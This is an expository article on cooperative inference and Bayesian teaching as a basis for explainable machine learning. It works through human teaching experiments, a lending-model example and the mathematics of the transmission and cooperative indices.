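# Cooperative Inference as a Model of Explainable Machine Learning

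## Explaining a model by choosing what to show

Explainable machine learning is the study of how to make a trained model's behaviour understandable to the people who use it, check it or live with its decisions. One line of work treats explanation as teaching. The explaining system is the teacher and chooses what to show, and the learner, usually a human user, draws a conclusion about the model from it. Cooperative inference is the mathematical account of teaching and learning in which the teacher considers how the learner will interpret what is shown, and the learner takes into account how the teacher chose it.

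Cognitive scientists developed the theory to describe how people teach one another. A group at Rutgers University in Newark then applied it to AI. XAITK's *Bayesian Teaching for XAI*, a short project page on that work, states the group's position that producing explanations and learning from them both depend on cooperative inference. The group has applied the idea to models that classify emotions in faces, objects in photographs and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays.

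### Opaque models and explanation after the fact

A modern machine-learning model has a very large number of internal quantities, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2017), Yang and Shafto gave the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, with its roughly 20,000 nodes. Each quantity can be inspected, but they depend on one another in such complicated ways that a reader learns almost nothing from a list of them. Yang and Shafto doubted that even technical experts fully understand their own models. Current models are far larger. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's computations from its internals, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of that field, judged that they had succeeded mostly with toy models and small parts of bigger ones.

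The opacity matters because institutions act on the models' outputs. For example, algorithms help decide who gets a loan or how long a prison sentence should be, and someone needs to be able to check them for racial or gender bias (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017, *Optimal Cooperative Inference*).

Explanation after the fact leaves the model as it is and gives the user something easier to take in. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss three popular classes of method:

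- Explanation by examples shows selected cases, usually from the training data. To convey what a classifier counts as a cat, the system might show a few of the training images that most influenced the category.
- Explanation by features points to parts of a single input. For images the usual form is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions that most affected the output.
- Mimic learning replaces the model with a simpler substitute. The method LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the original's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one case, so that a handful of weights stand in for a complicated decision boundary.

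Yang, Folke and Shafto describe all of these techniques with the same few components, although the techniques look quite different and people usually classify them by what appears on the screen. The *target inference* is the fact about the model that the explanation should convey, such as the label the model gave to one image, or the boundary between its "yes" and "no" cases. The explanation is whatever the user sees. The *learner model* is a computational stand-in for the user that estimates how strongly the user would come to believe the target after seeing a given explanation. The teacher uses the learner model to choose among the available explanations.

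Proponents of cooperative inference claim that every explanation method has a learner model, even if its designers never wrote one down. For example, someone who publishes a list of feature weights assumes that readers will combine the weights in a particular way. If readers combine them differently, even a correct explanation can fail.

There is good evidence that readers do something else. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting how a model would label wines described by five attributes. Some of the students saw scores for how important each attribute had been. Of these, some looked up the most important attributes and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values. Others guessed which way each attribute pushed the result and added up the scores. A few looked only at the pattern of scores, which is a mistake because an attribute's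 importance depends on its value. One student stopped using the scores because predictions based on them had sometimes been wrong. A single learner model would not have described all of these students.

The choice of target depends on what the user is trying to do. In an example from Yang, Folke and Shafto, a doctor wants to know why a classifier found cancer in one patient's image, so the target is the decision boundary around that image. The chief radiologist at the same hospital wants to decide which images the system can handle without a human, so the target is the overall boundary, especially the regions where it differs from the true boundary. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which proposes a cognitive model of how people understand explanations, also counts the user's goals, the user's knowledge and how the explanation is displayed among the influences on understanding.

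### Bayes' rule and a lending model

To predict what a user will conclude, the teacher needs a rule for how evidence changes belief. Cooperative inference uses Bayes' rule, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write for a hypothesis h and data d in this form:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the *prior*, the learner's degree of belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the belief afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to one.

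Suppose a lending model rejects every applicant whose income is below a cutoff. A user knows that the cutoff is either 30 thousand or 50 thousand and thinks the two are equally likely, so each hypothesis has a prior of ½. The system shows the user one rejected applicant, whose income is 20 thousand. The model would reject this applicant under either cutoff, so the likelihood is 1 for both hypotheses. The posterior for a cutoff of 50 thousand is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 1 × ½), which is still ½, so the user has learned a true fact about the model but nothing about which cutoff it uses.

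Now suppose the system shows "income 40, rejected" instead. A model with a cutoff of 30 would have accepted this applicant, so the likelihood is 0 for 30 and 1 for 50. The posterior for 50 is (1 × ½) / (0 × ½ + 1 × ½), or 1, so the cutoff must be 50. Both cases are true, so truth alone can't determine which one to show.

The likelihoods also depend on how the learner thinks the case was chosen. The calculation above assumes that someone picked an applicant without regard to the decision and then reported the decision, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths call weak sampling. A learner might instead assume that the case was drawn at random from the rejections, which they call strong sampling. Suppose the rejected applicants would have incomes of 10 and 20 if the cutoff were 30, and of 10, 20 and 40 if it were 50. The probability of drawing the applicant at 20 is then one in two under the lower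 cutoff and one in three under the higher one, so the same card, "income 20, rejected", now raises the learner's belief in the cutoff of 30 from 50% to 60%.

### Evidence that arrives and evidence that someone chooses

In both versions the selection is random, but teachers choose what to show, and people know this. Shafto, Goodman and Frank illustrate the difference in *Learning from others* with a search for good coffee in Paris. A tourist buys coffee in one café, but he probably picked the café at random, so his choice is very weak evidence about the coffee. A woman from your neighbourhood buys a cup in a second café. She may know the coffee is good, or she may have been in a hurry. In a third café, another neighbour sees you and nods at her cup. All three bought coffee and looked at it, but the nod is the best evidence because she meant you to learn from it.

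They make the same point more exactly with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. If you consider only the physical event, three possibilities are equally likely: the first button works the light, the second does, or both are needed. If Bob knows how the box works and wants light, it is most likely that both are needed, since otherwise he could have pressed just the one that works. The inference is stronger still if Bob is showing you how the box works, because he would expect a double press to confuse you if one button were enough.

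### Three arrangements of teacher and learner

A teacher and learner can take each other into account to different degrees. In the first arrangement, the learner treats each case as if it had turned up by chance, an assumption found in most formal models of learning. Such a learner stays at 50/50 after seeing "income 20, rejected", no matter who shows it or why.

The second arrangement adds a teacher who anticipates how that learner will reason. If the true cutoff is 50, the teacher works out what the learner would believe after each available case, and shows the applicant at 40. In machine teaching, the teacher always picks the single best set of data, often the smallest sufficient set. In Bayesian teaching, a related method, the teacher is more likely to pick evidence the more strongly it would lead the learner to believe the target. Choosing probabilistically has a practical advantage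 because, as Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths note, always picking the best example is ideal only for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner reasons.

How well this works depends on which examples the teacher can show. Yang, Yu and colleagues consider a classifier whose cutoff is 1, 2 or 3 and let the teacher present two labelled points between 0 and 3. For a cutoff of 2, the best pair is "1, no" and "2, yes", which rules out the other two cutoffs. Cutoffs 1 and 3 can each be singled out by a pair too, so the learner always gets the right answer. But if every available pair must include the point 0, the best pair for a cutoff of 2 leaves two possible cutoffs, and the best pair for 3 leaves all three. The learner's average probability of being right then drops to about 61%.

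In the third arrangement, which is cooperative inference proper, each party reasons about the other. If the lender can show only rejected applicants and the cutoff is 30, no case will convince a learner who takes cases at face value that the cutoff is 30. But a learner who expects help can reason that a lender with a cutoff of 50 would have shown the applicant with an income of 40, so "income 20, rejected" becomes evidence for 30.

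A learner who reasons this way can learn considerably faster. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) proves, under mild assumptions, that a learning algorithm that corrects for its teacher's selection improves on one that doesn't, and reports experiments with machine and human teachers that support this result. But Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that while instruction helps children learn the target material quickly, it also limits the hypotheses they consider. A child who watches a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy has reason to think that the toy has only one. Users of an explanation could make the same inference about a model. If they assume a helpful teacher, they will take whatever the explanation omits to be absent or unimportant. A system that selected its examples on some other basis will then mislead them, even if every example is true.

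Much of the work on explaining AI in this tradition uses only the second arrangement. Yang and Shafto describe Bayesian teaching as a one-step approximation of the full mutual reasoning, and the framework of Yang, Folke and Shafto treats the human user as a passive recipient. This makes the computation easier, but experiments are needed to determine whether real users are so passive.

### Testing whether the user has understood

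Experiments in this literature usually measure understanding by *fidelity*, which is how often a person's prediction of the model's output matches the actual output. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is how often the person's judgement matches the truth. An experienced loan officer might be very good at telling who will repay but very bad at guessing whom the model will reject, and so have high accuracy and low fidelity. The distinction matters because people tend towards belief projection, which means they expect the model to give the answer they would give themselves. Someone who does this and is good at the task will seem to understand the model whenever it is right.

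Fidelity is easy to score and hard to fake, and I would want to keep some test like it, but it is a narrow test.

Yang and Shafto say an explanation should help a user do five things: predict the model's outputs, understand why it produces them, understand when it will fail, trust it, and know how to correct it. Fidelity measures the first directly and the rest only in part. Yang and Shafto also concede that examples don't cover everything philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by "explanation".

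An explanation can even do harm. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples tend to be persuasive and often make users rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions are wrong. For most methods, nobody knows whether an explanation will help or harm. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm that 128 of these, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for human testing only in titles and abstracts. But even if they missed nine such papers for every one they found, the share would be only about 7%.

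The Rutgers group and others who model explanation as teaching have run some of these rare tests. Their results bear on what an explanation should contain for a given target and learner, and on whether a model of a helpful teacher and a reasoning learner describes what users need.

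## The rectangle game: how people choose examples and interpret chosen ones

An early test of cooperative inference used a simple game. A teacher who knows where a rectangle lies on a board marks a few points and labels each as inside or outside it. A learner sees only the labelled points and tries to draw the rectangle. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented a model of this kind of teaching in 2008. Shafto and colleagues developed it in 2014 with three experiments, one each on rectangles, categories with a typical member, and networks of causes and effects.

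The game suits a mathematical theory because every possible answer is a rectangle on the board, so the experimenter can list the hypotheses in advance. To calculate predictions, Shafto and colleagues treated the board as a six-by-six grid, which gives 196 rectangles of the sizes they considered and 5,040 labelled pairs of points.

### Two equations that depend on each other

The model has one equation for each party. The teacher's choice of data d for a hypothesis h follows

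P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

and the learner's conclusion follows

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first equation, the teacher favours data that would lead the learner to believe the true hypothesis. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's probability of choosing the data as the likelihood. Each equation depends on the other's result, so Shafto and colleagues start from a teacher who picks true examples at random and apply the equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) uses the same starting point for neural-network teachers.

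A small version of the game uses three cells in a row. The concept is an unbroken stretch of one, two or three cells, which makes six possibilities, and the teacher labels two cells as inside or outside it. If the true stretch covers all three cells, the teacher can show the left and middle cells, the middle and right cells, or the two ends. "Left and middle inside" also fits a stretch of just those two cells, so a learner who doesn't consider why the teacher chose them gives the right answer a probability of ½. The same is true of "middle and right inside". Only the full stretch fits "both ends inside", so that pair gives the right answer a probability of 1. The teacher chooses each pair in proportion to these probabilities, so she shows the two ends half the time.

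The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best example. The calculation above uses α = 1. At α = 0 she would pick among the three true pairs at random, and at α = 2 she would show the two ends two-thirds of the time. As α grows further, she shows them almost every time. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout instead of fitting it to the data, so a good fit counts in the model's favour.

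The learner can also benefit from knowing how the teacher chooses examples. Suppose he sees "left inside, right outside", which fits both the left cell alone and the left two cells. Taken literally, this pair makes the two equally likely. But a teacher who has the left cell alone in mind shows this pair only a fifth of the time, because two other pairs identify that cell outright. A teacher who has the left two cells in mind shows it a third of the time, because no pair identifies them outright. A learner who knows this raises his belief in the left two cells from 50% to 62.5%, and another round of mutual reasoning raises it to about 69%.

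### Why opposite corners are best

Suppose the teacher may mark two points inside the rectangle on the full board. If she marks two near the middle, many smaller rectangles also fit them. If she marks opposite corners, every other rectangle that contains both points is larger than the true one. The learner can discount those larger rectangles, because a teacher with one of them in mind would have put the points further apart. He therefore draws the tightest rectangle around the two points, and a teacher who expects this has even more reason to mark the corners.

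Similarly, the most useful points outside the rectangle lie just beyond an edge, where they rule out the most alternatives. Shafto and colleagues point out that a learner who assumes nothing about a teacher needs six particular points to be certain, four just outside the edges and two inside. Those could take a long time to turn up by chance.

### Rectangles, line lengths and causes

Seventy-three undergraduates at the University of Louisville played the rectangle game. Eighteen acted as teachers and then as learners. Another 26 acted only as learners, using points they believed a teacher had chosen. The remaining 29 picked their own two points on the board and then saw the labels. The experimenters described a partner, but nobody actually had one.

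The teachers chose points as the model predicts. After adjusting for area, Shafto and colleagues found that 87% of the points inside rectangles were in the corners. Of the points outside, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle and none were in the farthest. Points chosen at random would have been spread evenly, both inside and outside.

The learners' results were less clear. When both points were inside the rectangle, people who believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while people who had picked their own points didn't. When one point was inside and one outside, only those who had taught first placed the inside point in a corner. The comparison is also imperfect because the people without a teacher saw different points. And a learner who assumes strong sampling, meaning that the points are a random sample from inside the rectangle,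 would also favour small rectangles, though less strongly. The tight rectangles alone are therefore weak evidence that learners were thinking about a teacher's intentions.

The experiment on categories deals with both problems. Shafto and colleagues made 27 cards called "widgets", each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, with most lengths near the middle of the range. They asked 28 Berkeley undergraduates to pick three cards that would teach someone what lengths widgets have. Random draws from the set would usually produce three medium lines, but the cooperative model favours one short, one medium and one long line, which show the centre and extent of the category. Nearly half the participants chose that combination, and the cooperative model fitted the choices far better than strong sampling did.

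Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated how likely new lines of various lengths were to be widgets. Some saw cards that earlier participants had chosen, and others saw random cards. Within each group, the experimenters told half the people that a teacher had selected the cards and half that the cards were a random sample. People who were told that a teacher had selected the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines, whichever kind of cards they saw. This is the best evidence in the 2014 paper that learners consider how examples were chosen, because what people were told varied while the actual source of the cards stayed the same.

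The experiment on causes used three variables with made-up names such as "ziffing", connected by arrows that showed which variables tended to switch on which others. Of 86 Louisville undergraduates, 30 taught first. They chose two variables to switch on to show how the system worked to a learner who could not see the arrows. For example, when two separate causes have one effect, the model predicts that teachers will switch on each cause in turn. Across three types of network, the model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.94 to 0.97.

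Learners then saw some deliberately ambiguous lessons. For example, someone might switch on the same variable twice, with all three variables coming on both times. That variable might cause both of the others directly (a common cause), or it might cause one that in turn causes the other (a chain). A teacher demonstrating a chain would have switched on the middle variable the second time, so the repetition suggests a common cause. Participants who believed the person was teaching drew this inference more strongly than those who thought the person was still working out the system. The difference was clear for participants who had taught first and borderline (p = 0.054) for those who hadn't.

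All three experiments compared the cooperative model only with forms of random selection, not with rules of thumb. A teacher who always shows extremes might mark the corners or pick the shortest and longest lines without thinking about the learner.

Some older data conflict with this simple rule. In 1997, Judith Avrahami and colleagues asked people to teach categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart near the category boundary, and these teachers preferred examples well away from it. Shafto and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by giving their model a learner who might mistake a borderline case for a member of the other category. They made this change after the results were known, so it is weaker support than a prediction would have been. The change still matters for explaining a classifier, because a case close to the decision boundary is a good example only if the user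 can see which side it is on.

More recent work compares the theory with stronger alternatives. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) takes its candidate models from a study of human teachers by Harootonian and colleagues. The teacher watches a learner move through a network of paths and then chooses one connection to reveal. One family of models infers what the learner already knows. Another uses only visible features of the connection, such as its position in the network, and a third treats the task as a puzzle with no learner. Unlike the 2014 experiments, this kind of comparison can distinguish reasoning about a learner from following an effective habit.

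How well people teach may also depend on who is learning. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) reviews evidence that people teach other people simple concepts almost optimally. But it cites an experiment in which people failed to teach simple reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) to follow a trail across a three-by-three grid.

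### When children treat an omission as evidence

The equations also account for how a trusting learner interprets an omission. A helpful teacher who knew that a toy did four things would show all four, since omitting any of them would give the learner more possibilities to consider.

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this with 85 preschoolers at a science museum. The toy they used could squeak, light up and play notes, and it had a hidden mirror. For one group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third group, the adult pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. Each child then played with the toy alone.

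| What the child saw | Average time playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. Those children had the same friendly adult, the same words and the same squeak, but the interruption gave them a reason why she might have left something out. They then found nearly twice as many of the other functions.

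In a second experiment with 64 children, some were taught directly and others overheard the lesson. Children taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard the adult teaching another child found a similar number, 0.75. Those who overheard the adult teaching their parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted that children would find more functions after overhearing a parent's lesson than another child's. Another child presumably knows about as much as the observer, so a lesson for that child should also be complete for the observer, but a lesson for an adult might leave out things adults already know. They concede that children may have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although these children learned to make the squeak just as well.

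The interrupted lesson gives some reason to hope that users won't assume an explanation of a machine-learning model lists every reason if they are told it is incomplete. However, a preschooler playing with a toy is very different from a loan officer using a classifier, so the result may not carry over.

### How many steps people reason

We can't tell from the 2014 experiments how many of the full model's steps of mutual reasoning people carry out. Shafto and colleagues never compared the full model with a teacher who takes only one step, and they stress that their equations describe the outcome of the reasoning, which people might reach without going through those steps.

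Across the rectangle and causal experiments, people who taught before they learned showed all seven effects that the model predicts for learners, while people who only learned showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full chain of reasoning is very demanding, and that someone who has just taught can take a shortcut by remembering which examples she used for which concept.

More direct evidence comes from teachers who can't be trusted. In the equations, a negative α describes someone who chooses true examples that will mislead the learner. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, ran the rectangle game online with 798 people and then with another 804. They introduced a student called Ellie, who in some versions earned more if the participant guessed well. In others she earned more if the participant guessed badly, but she was not allowed to lie,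 and participants were told whether she knew that they were aware of her motive. In a further version, a computer generated the points at random and Ellie only labelled them. Everyone saw the same points on the rectangles that the researchers analysed, so any difference in guesses had to come from what participants believed about where the points came from.

Those differences were small in the first experiment. People drew slightly tighter rectangles for a helpful Ellie, but they tended to draw tight rectangles for everyone. In the second experiment, participants could see the true rectangle after some of the practice rounds, and their answers moved closer to the model's predictions. More than 80% of those who had read a story about an unhelpful Ellie could say afterwards that she had been unhelpful, but the group still drew rectangles roughly as if the points were random, rather than the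 larger ones that are best against a deceiver according to the model. Many said they hadn't known what to do with the clues and had guessed.

So people could recognise the other party's intention without working out what followed from it. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) found something similar on the teacher's side. In its experiment, senders had the same interests as the receivers they advised, and knew that the receivers were wary of them. Most senders communicated less well than they could have, and many sent messages that would have been best only for a trusting audience. This was mainly because they failed to think through how a wary receiver would respond to each message, not because they had wrong beliefs about the receivers. Prompting them to think it through helped.

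These results suggest that people reason only shallowly about each other in unfamiliar situations. The model's success with helpful teachers is compatible with this, since a learner with a helpful teacher can get by with simply drawing the smallest rectangle that fits. The rectangle game is also easier than real teaching in another way. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* notes that the game gives both players practically the same set of hypotheses, whereas real teachers usually know a great deal that their pupils don't. Someone explaining an image classifier can't assume that the user has even thought of the rule it follows.

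### Help that nobody offered

Users of an explanation may wrongly assume that its source is trying to help them. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, report that participants in the rectangle game assumed the source of the points was helpful unless they had explicit feedback to the contrary. Even with feedback, participants adjusted less than they should have under the Bayesian model. They also had trouble treating random points as random.

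Practice as a teacher made this last problem worse, even though the 2014 study found that teaching first improves learning. The two results could both be explained if practice strengthens people's expectation that someone chose the examples with care, which helps them when it is correct but misleads them when nobody chose the examples. Practice doesn't seem to help people handle deception either. *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, another follow-up by the same team (Alister, Ransom and Perfors), used the same game and reached the conclusion in its title.

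None of these experiments directly tests whether people believe a machine is trying to help them. The closest is the version with computer-generated points, where participants knew the points were random but still favoured small rectangles, though less than when Ellie was helpful. Alister and colleagues suggest a possible reason unrelated to trust. People may expect small or medium rectangles before they see any points, whereas the model treats all sizes as equally likely.

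People may infer a smaller rectangle because they assume the examples were chosen to help them. If so, a user who sees three rejected applicants that the software picked at random may think they show the limits of the model's rule, and conclude that the model rejects fewer kinds of people than it does.

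## A two-by-two example of mutual reasoning

A user who expects helpful examples learns more from them but is misled more by carelessly chosen ones. The lending model from the first section is small enough to calculate both effects exactly. Its cutoff is either 30 or 50 thousand, and the user thinks the two are equally likely. The system can show only rejected applicants, one with an income of 20 thousand and one with an income of 40 thousand.

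| Card shown to the user | Cutoff 30 | Cutoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "Income 20, rejected" | 1 | 1 |
| "Income 40, rejected" | 0 | 1 |

A 1 means the card is true under that cutoff, and a 0 means it is false. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang and colleagues use the same matrix, without the lending story, to introduce their theory.

### Dividing rows and columns in turn

The theory consists of two equations, close to those for the rectangle game:

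P_L(h | D) = P_T(D | h) P_L0(h) / P_L(D)

P_T(D | h) = P_L(h | D) P_T0(D) / P_T(h)

L stands for the learner, T for the teacher, h for a concept and D for a data set. The exponent α is now fixed at 1. The learner has a prior over concepts, P_L0(h), and the teacher has a prior over data sets, P_T0(D), which is how likely she is to show each data set before considering what it teaches.

If both priors are uniform, division alone solves the equations. Dividing each row of the matrix by its sum gives the learner's beliefs, and dividing each column of the result by its sum gives the teacher's choices. The two parties then repeat both steps, a procedure called Sinkhorn iteration.

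In the lending example, the first division turns the top row into ½ and ½, the beliefs of a user who takes the card at face value. The column for a cutoff of 50 now holds ½ and 1. Dividing it by its sum gives ⅓ and ⅔, so a lender with that cutoff shows the applicant with an income of 40 two-thirds of the time. A lender with a cutoff of 30 has only one true card to show, so always shows the applicant with an income of 20. The top row is now 1 and ⅓, and dividing it by its sum gives ¾ and ¼. The user's belief in a cutoff of 30 after seeing "income 20, rejected" has therefore risen from ½ to ¾.

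Further rounds raise it to 5/6, then 7/8, and after k rounds it is 1 − 1/(2k). In the limit, the card "income 20, rejected" can only mean a cutoff of 30, and the card "income 40, rejected" can only mean a cutoff of 50.

Reaching 99% certainty takes 50 rounds, far more than anyone could work through, and the rectangle-game experiments suggest that people manage few steps. But a user who expects the lender to always show the best card can use the shortcut from the first section and reach certainty in one step.

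### A score for the pair

Yang and colleagues measure success with the *transmission index*, the average probability that the learner recovers the concept the teacher had in mind:

TI = (1/|H|) Σ L_ij T_ij

|H| is the number of concepts, L_ij is the learner's belief in concept j after seeing data set i, and T_ij is the probability that the teacher shows data set i for concept j. The sum runs over every combination of the two.

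After the first round, a lender with a cutoff of 30 always shows the applicant at 20, and the user gives the true cutoff a probability of ½. A lender with a cutoff of 50 shows the applicant at 20 a third of the time and the applicant at 40 otherwise, so the user gives the true cutoff an average probability of ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 1, or 5/6. The index is the average of ½ and 5/6, which is ⅔. After the second round it is 0.8, and after k rounds it is 2k/(2k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

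The *cooperative index* is the value of the transmission index once the iteration converges. It depends only on the starting matrix, so a designer could calculate it before showing users any explanations.

Both indices measure how well the learner's interpretations match the teacher's choices. If a teacher always uses the first card for the first concept and the second card for the second, and the learner reads them the other way round, the transmission index is 0, even though both teacher and learner are perfectly consistent.

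### When every concept gets its own card

For matrices with as many data sets as concepts, the paper's main theorem identifies those whose cooperative index is exactly 1. It uses positive diagonals, which match each concept with a different data set that is true of it. The lending matrix has only one positive diagonal, which matches the applicant at 20 with the lower cutoff and the applicant at 40 with the higher one. The reverse is impossible because "income 40, rejected" is false under a cutoff of 30.

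Yang and colleagues prove that a matrix with at least one positive diagonal has a cooperative index of 1 if and only if it has exactly one such diagonal. Equivalently, its rows and columns can be reordered so that all entries on the main diagonal are positive and all entries below it are zero.

The proof tracks the product of the entries along a positive diagonal. Each division raises this product or leaves it unchanged, so none of those entries can shrink to zero. Entries that are not on any positive diagonal do shrink to zero. If only one assignment of cards is possible, only that assignment remains at the end, and every card has one meaning. If two or more are possible, they all remain, and at least one card stays ambiguous.

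In a triangular matrix, the learner can find the assignment by elimination. Suppose the lending model could also have a cutoff of 70, and the system could also show a rejected applicant with an income of 60. If the cutoff is 30, the system can show only the applicant at 20. Since that applicant is already matched with 30, the applicant at 40 must be matched with a cutoff of 50, which leaves the applicant at 60 for a cutoff of 70. The same argument works for any number of cutoffs.

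Number words have this structure too. "Two of the apples are red" is literally true when three are red, but listeners normally take it to mean exactly two, because a helpful speaker would have said "three" if three were red. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, calculate that full mutual reasoning gives each number word its exact meaning, with an index of 1, compared with 0.5 after one step of reasoning.

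If the system could instead show only rejected applicants with incomes of 10 and 20, both cards would be true under both cutoffs and the matrix would contain only ones. Dividing each row or column by its sum gives ½ everywhere. However long the two parties continue, the index stays at ½, which is no better than guessing. They could have agreed beforehand that the applicant at 10 stands for the lower cutoff, but cooperative inference starts from the cards' existing meanings and cannot break the tie.

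Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extend these results by proving that the iteration converges even when the numbers of data sets and concepts differ, and that the index for square matrices is at least 1 divided by the number of positive diagonals. In one of their examples, two of three concepts share the same two data sets and the third has a data set of its own, which gives an index of ⅔. The index is the same whether or not the shared data sets also fit the third concept, because a cooperative teacher would never use them for it.

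### One exception in a hundred

The theorem relies on zeros in the matrix, which are rare in real models. Suppose the lending model with a cutoff of 30 still rejects one in a hundred applicants with an income of 40. The 0 in the matrix becomes 0.01, which creates a second positive diagonal, so the index can no longer be 1.

The cooperative index falls surprisingly far, to about 0.83, and the iteration now settles with the user 91% sure of a cutoff of 30 after "income 20, rejected". Even if the exceptions were a hundred times rarer, the index would be only 0.98. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove that the outcome changes continuously with the matrix, so a small enough change always has a small effect. But they note that no fixed multiple of the change limits the effect, and near a zero entry the effect can be many times larger than the change.

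A regression example in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* has the same structure as the lending matrix. The concepts are a straight line and a parabola. The teacher can show four points, which the two curves fit equally well, or six points, whose bump in the middle favours the parabola. The four points correspond to the applicant at 20. A cooperative learner who sees only four points infers a straight line, because a teacher with a parabola in mind would have shown all six.

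Whether the index reaches 1 depends on the assumed noise, meaning how far points may fall from the true curve. Yang and colleagues tried three distributions. With bounded noise, the six points can rule out a straight line completely, which provides the zero needed for an index of 1. With normal noise, or noise that allows more extreme values, the points can never completely rule out a straight line. Only the bounded distribution could bring the index to 1 whatever the size of the bump, given a suitable spread in the points.

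### Picking the clearest evidence

Before these indices existed, learning theorists measured how easy a concept is to teach by its *teaching dimension*, the size of the smallest data set that fits the concept and none of the alternatives. If there is no such set, the teaching dimension is infinite. In the lending example, a cutoff of 50 has a teaching dimension of 1, because the applicant at 40 is enough. For a cutoff of 30 it is infinite, because the only true card also fits 50. Yet a fully cooperative teacher and learner can convey either cutoff with one card. Teaching dimension measures how much data is needed to exclude every alternative, while the transmission index measures how often the learner infers the intended concept. Yang and colleagues combine the two in an expected teaching dimension, which weights the size of each data set by how likely it is to succeed.

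Teaching dimension suits machine teaching, where the learner doesn't consider why the teacher chose the data. For the first section's classifier with a cutoff of 1, 2 or 3, machine teaching has an index of 1 when all six pairs of points are available, and 0.611 when only the three pairs that include the point 0 are available.

Mutual reasoning does better with those three pairs. They form a triangular matrix, so the theorem gives a cooperative index of 1. The pair "0, no" and "3, yes" fits all three cutoffs, but the learner comes to infer a cutoff of 3 from it, because a helpful teacher would have used another pair for 1 or 2.

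With all six pairs the ranking is reversed. The cooperative equations then give an index of only about 0.73, because a teacher who chooses in proportion to the learner's belief sometimes shows ambiguous pairs, while a teacher who always picks the clearest pair never does. So mutual reasoning is most useful when some concepts have no conclusive evidence, and when conclusive evidence exists it is better to show it.

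### When nobody chose the examples

Now suppose that the software picks a rejected applicant at random, but the user believes that someone chose the case to be helpful. If the cutoff is 30, the user still infers it correctly, because the applicant at 20 is the only one the software can pick. If the cutoff is 50, the software picks the applicant at 20 half the time, and the user then becomes certain that the cutoff is 30. A loan adviser with this belief would encourage people on 40 thousand to apply, even though the model would reject them all.

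The table compares this user with two others who see the same randomly chosen cards. One takes each card at face value, and the other knows that the software drew it at random from the rejections.

| What the user assumes | Belief in 30 after "income 20, rejected" | Average belief in the truth if the cutoff is 30 | Average belief in the truth if the cutoff is 50 | Transmission index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
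| Nothing about selection | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Random selection (correct) | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Helpful selection (wrong) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The user with the false assumption gets the highest score. This is a weakness of the index, which averages the probabilities that a learner gives to the truth and so adds no extra penalty for being certain and wrong. A score based on the logarithm of those probabilities would add that penalty and rank this user last. The logarithmic score seems better suited to lending or medicine.

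The opposite mistake also gives an index of 0.75. If the lender always shows the most helpful card but the user takes it at face value, the user identifies a cutoff of 50 every time but considers both cutoffs equally likely when the true one is 30. This user is sometimes unsure but never certain of the wrong cutoff, and could still ask for another example.

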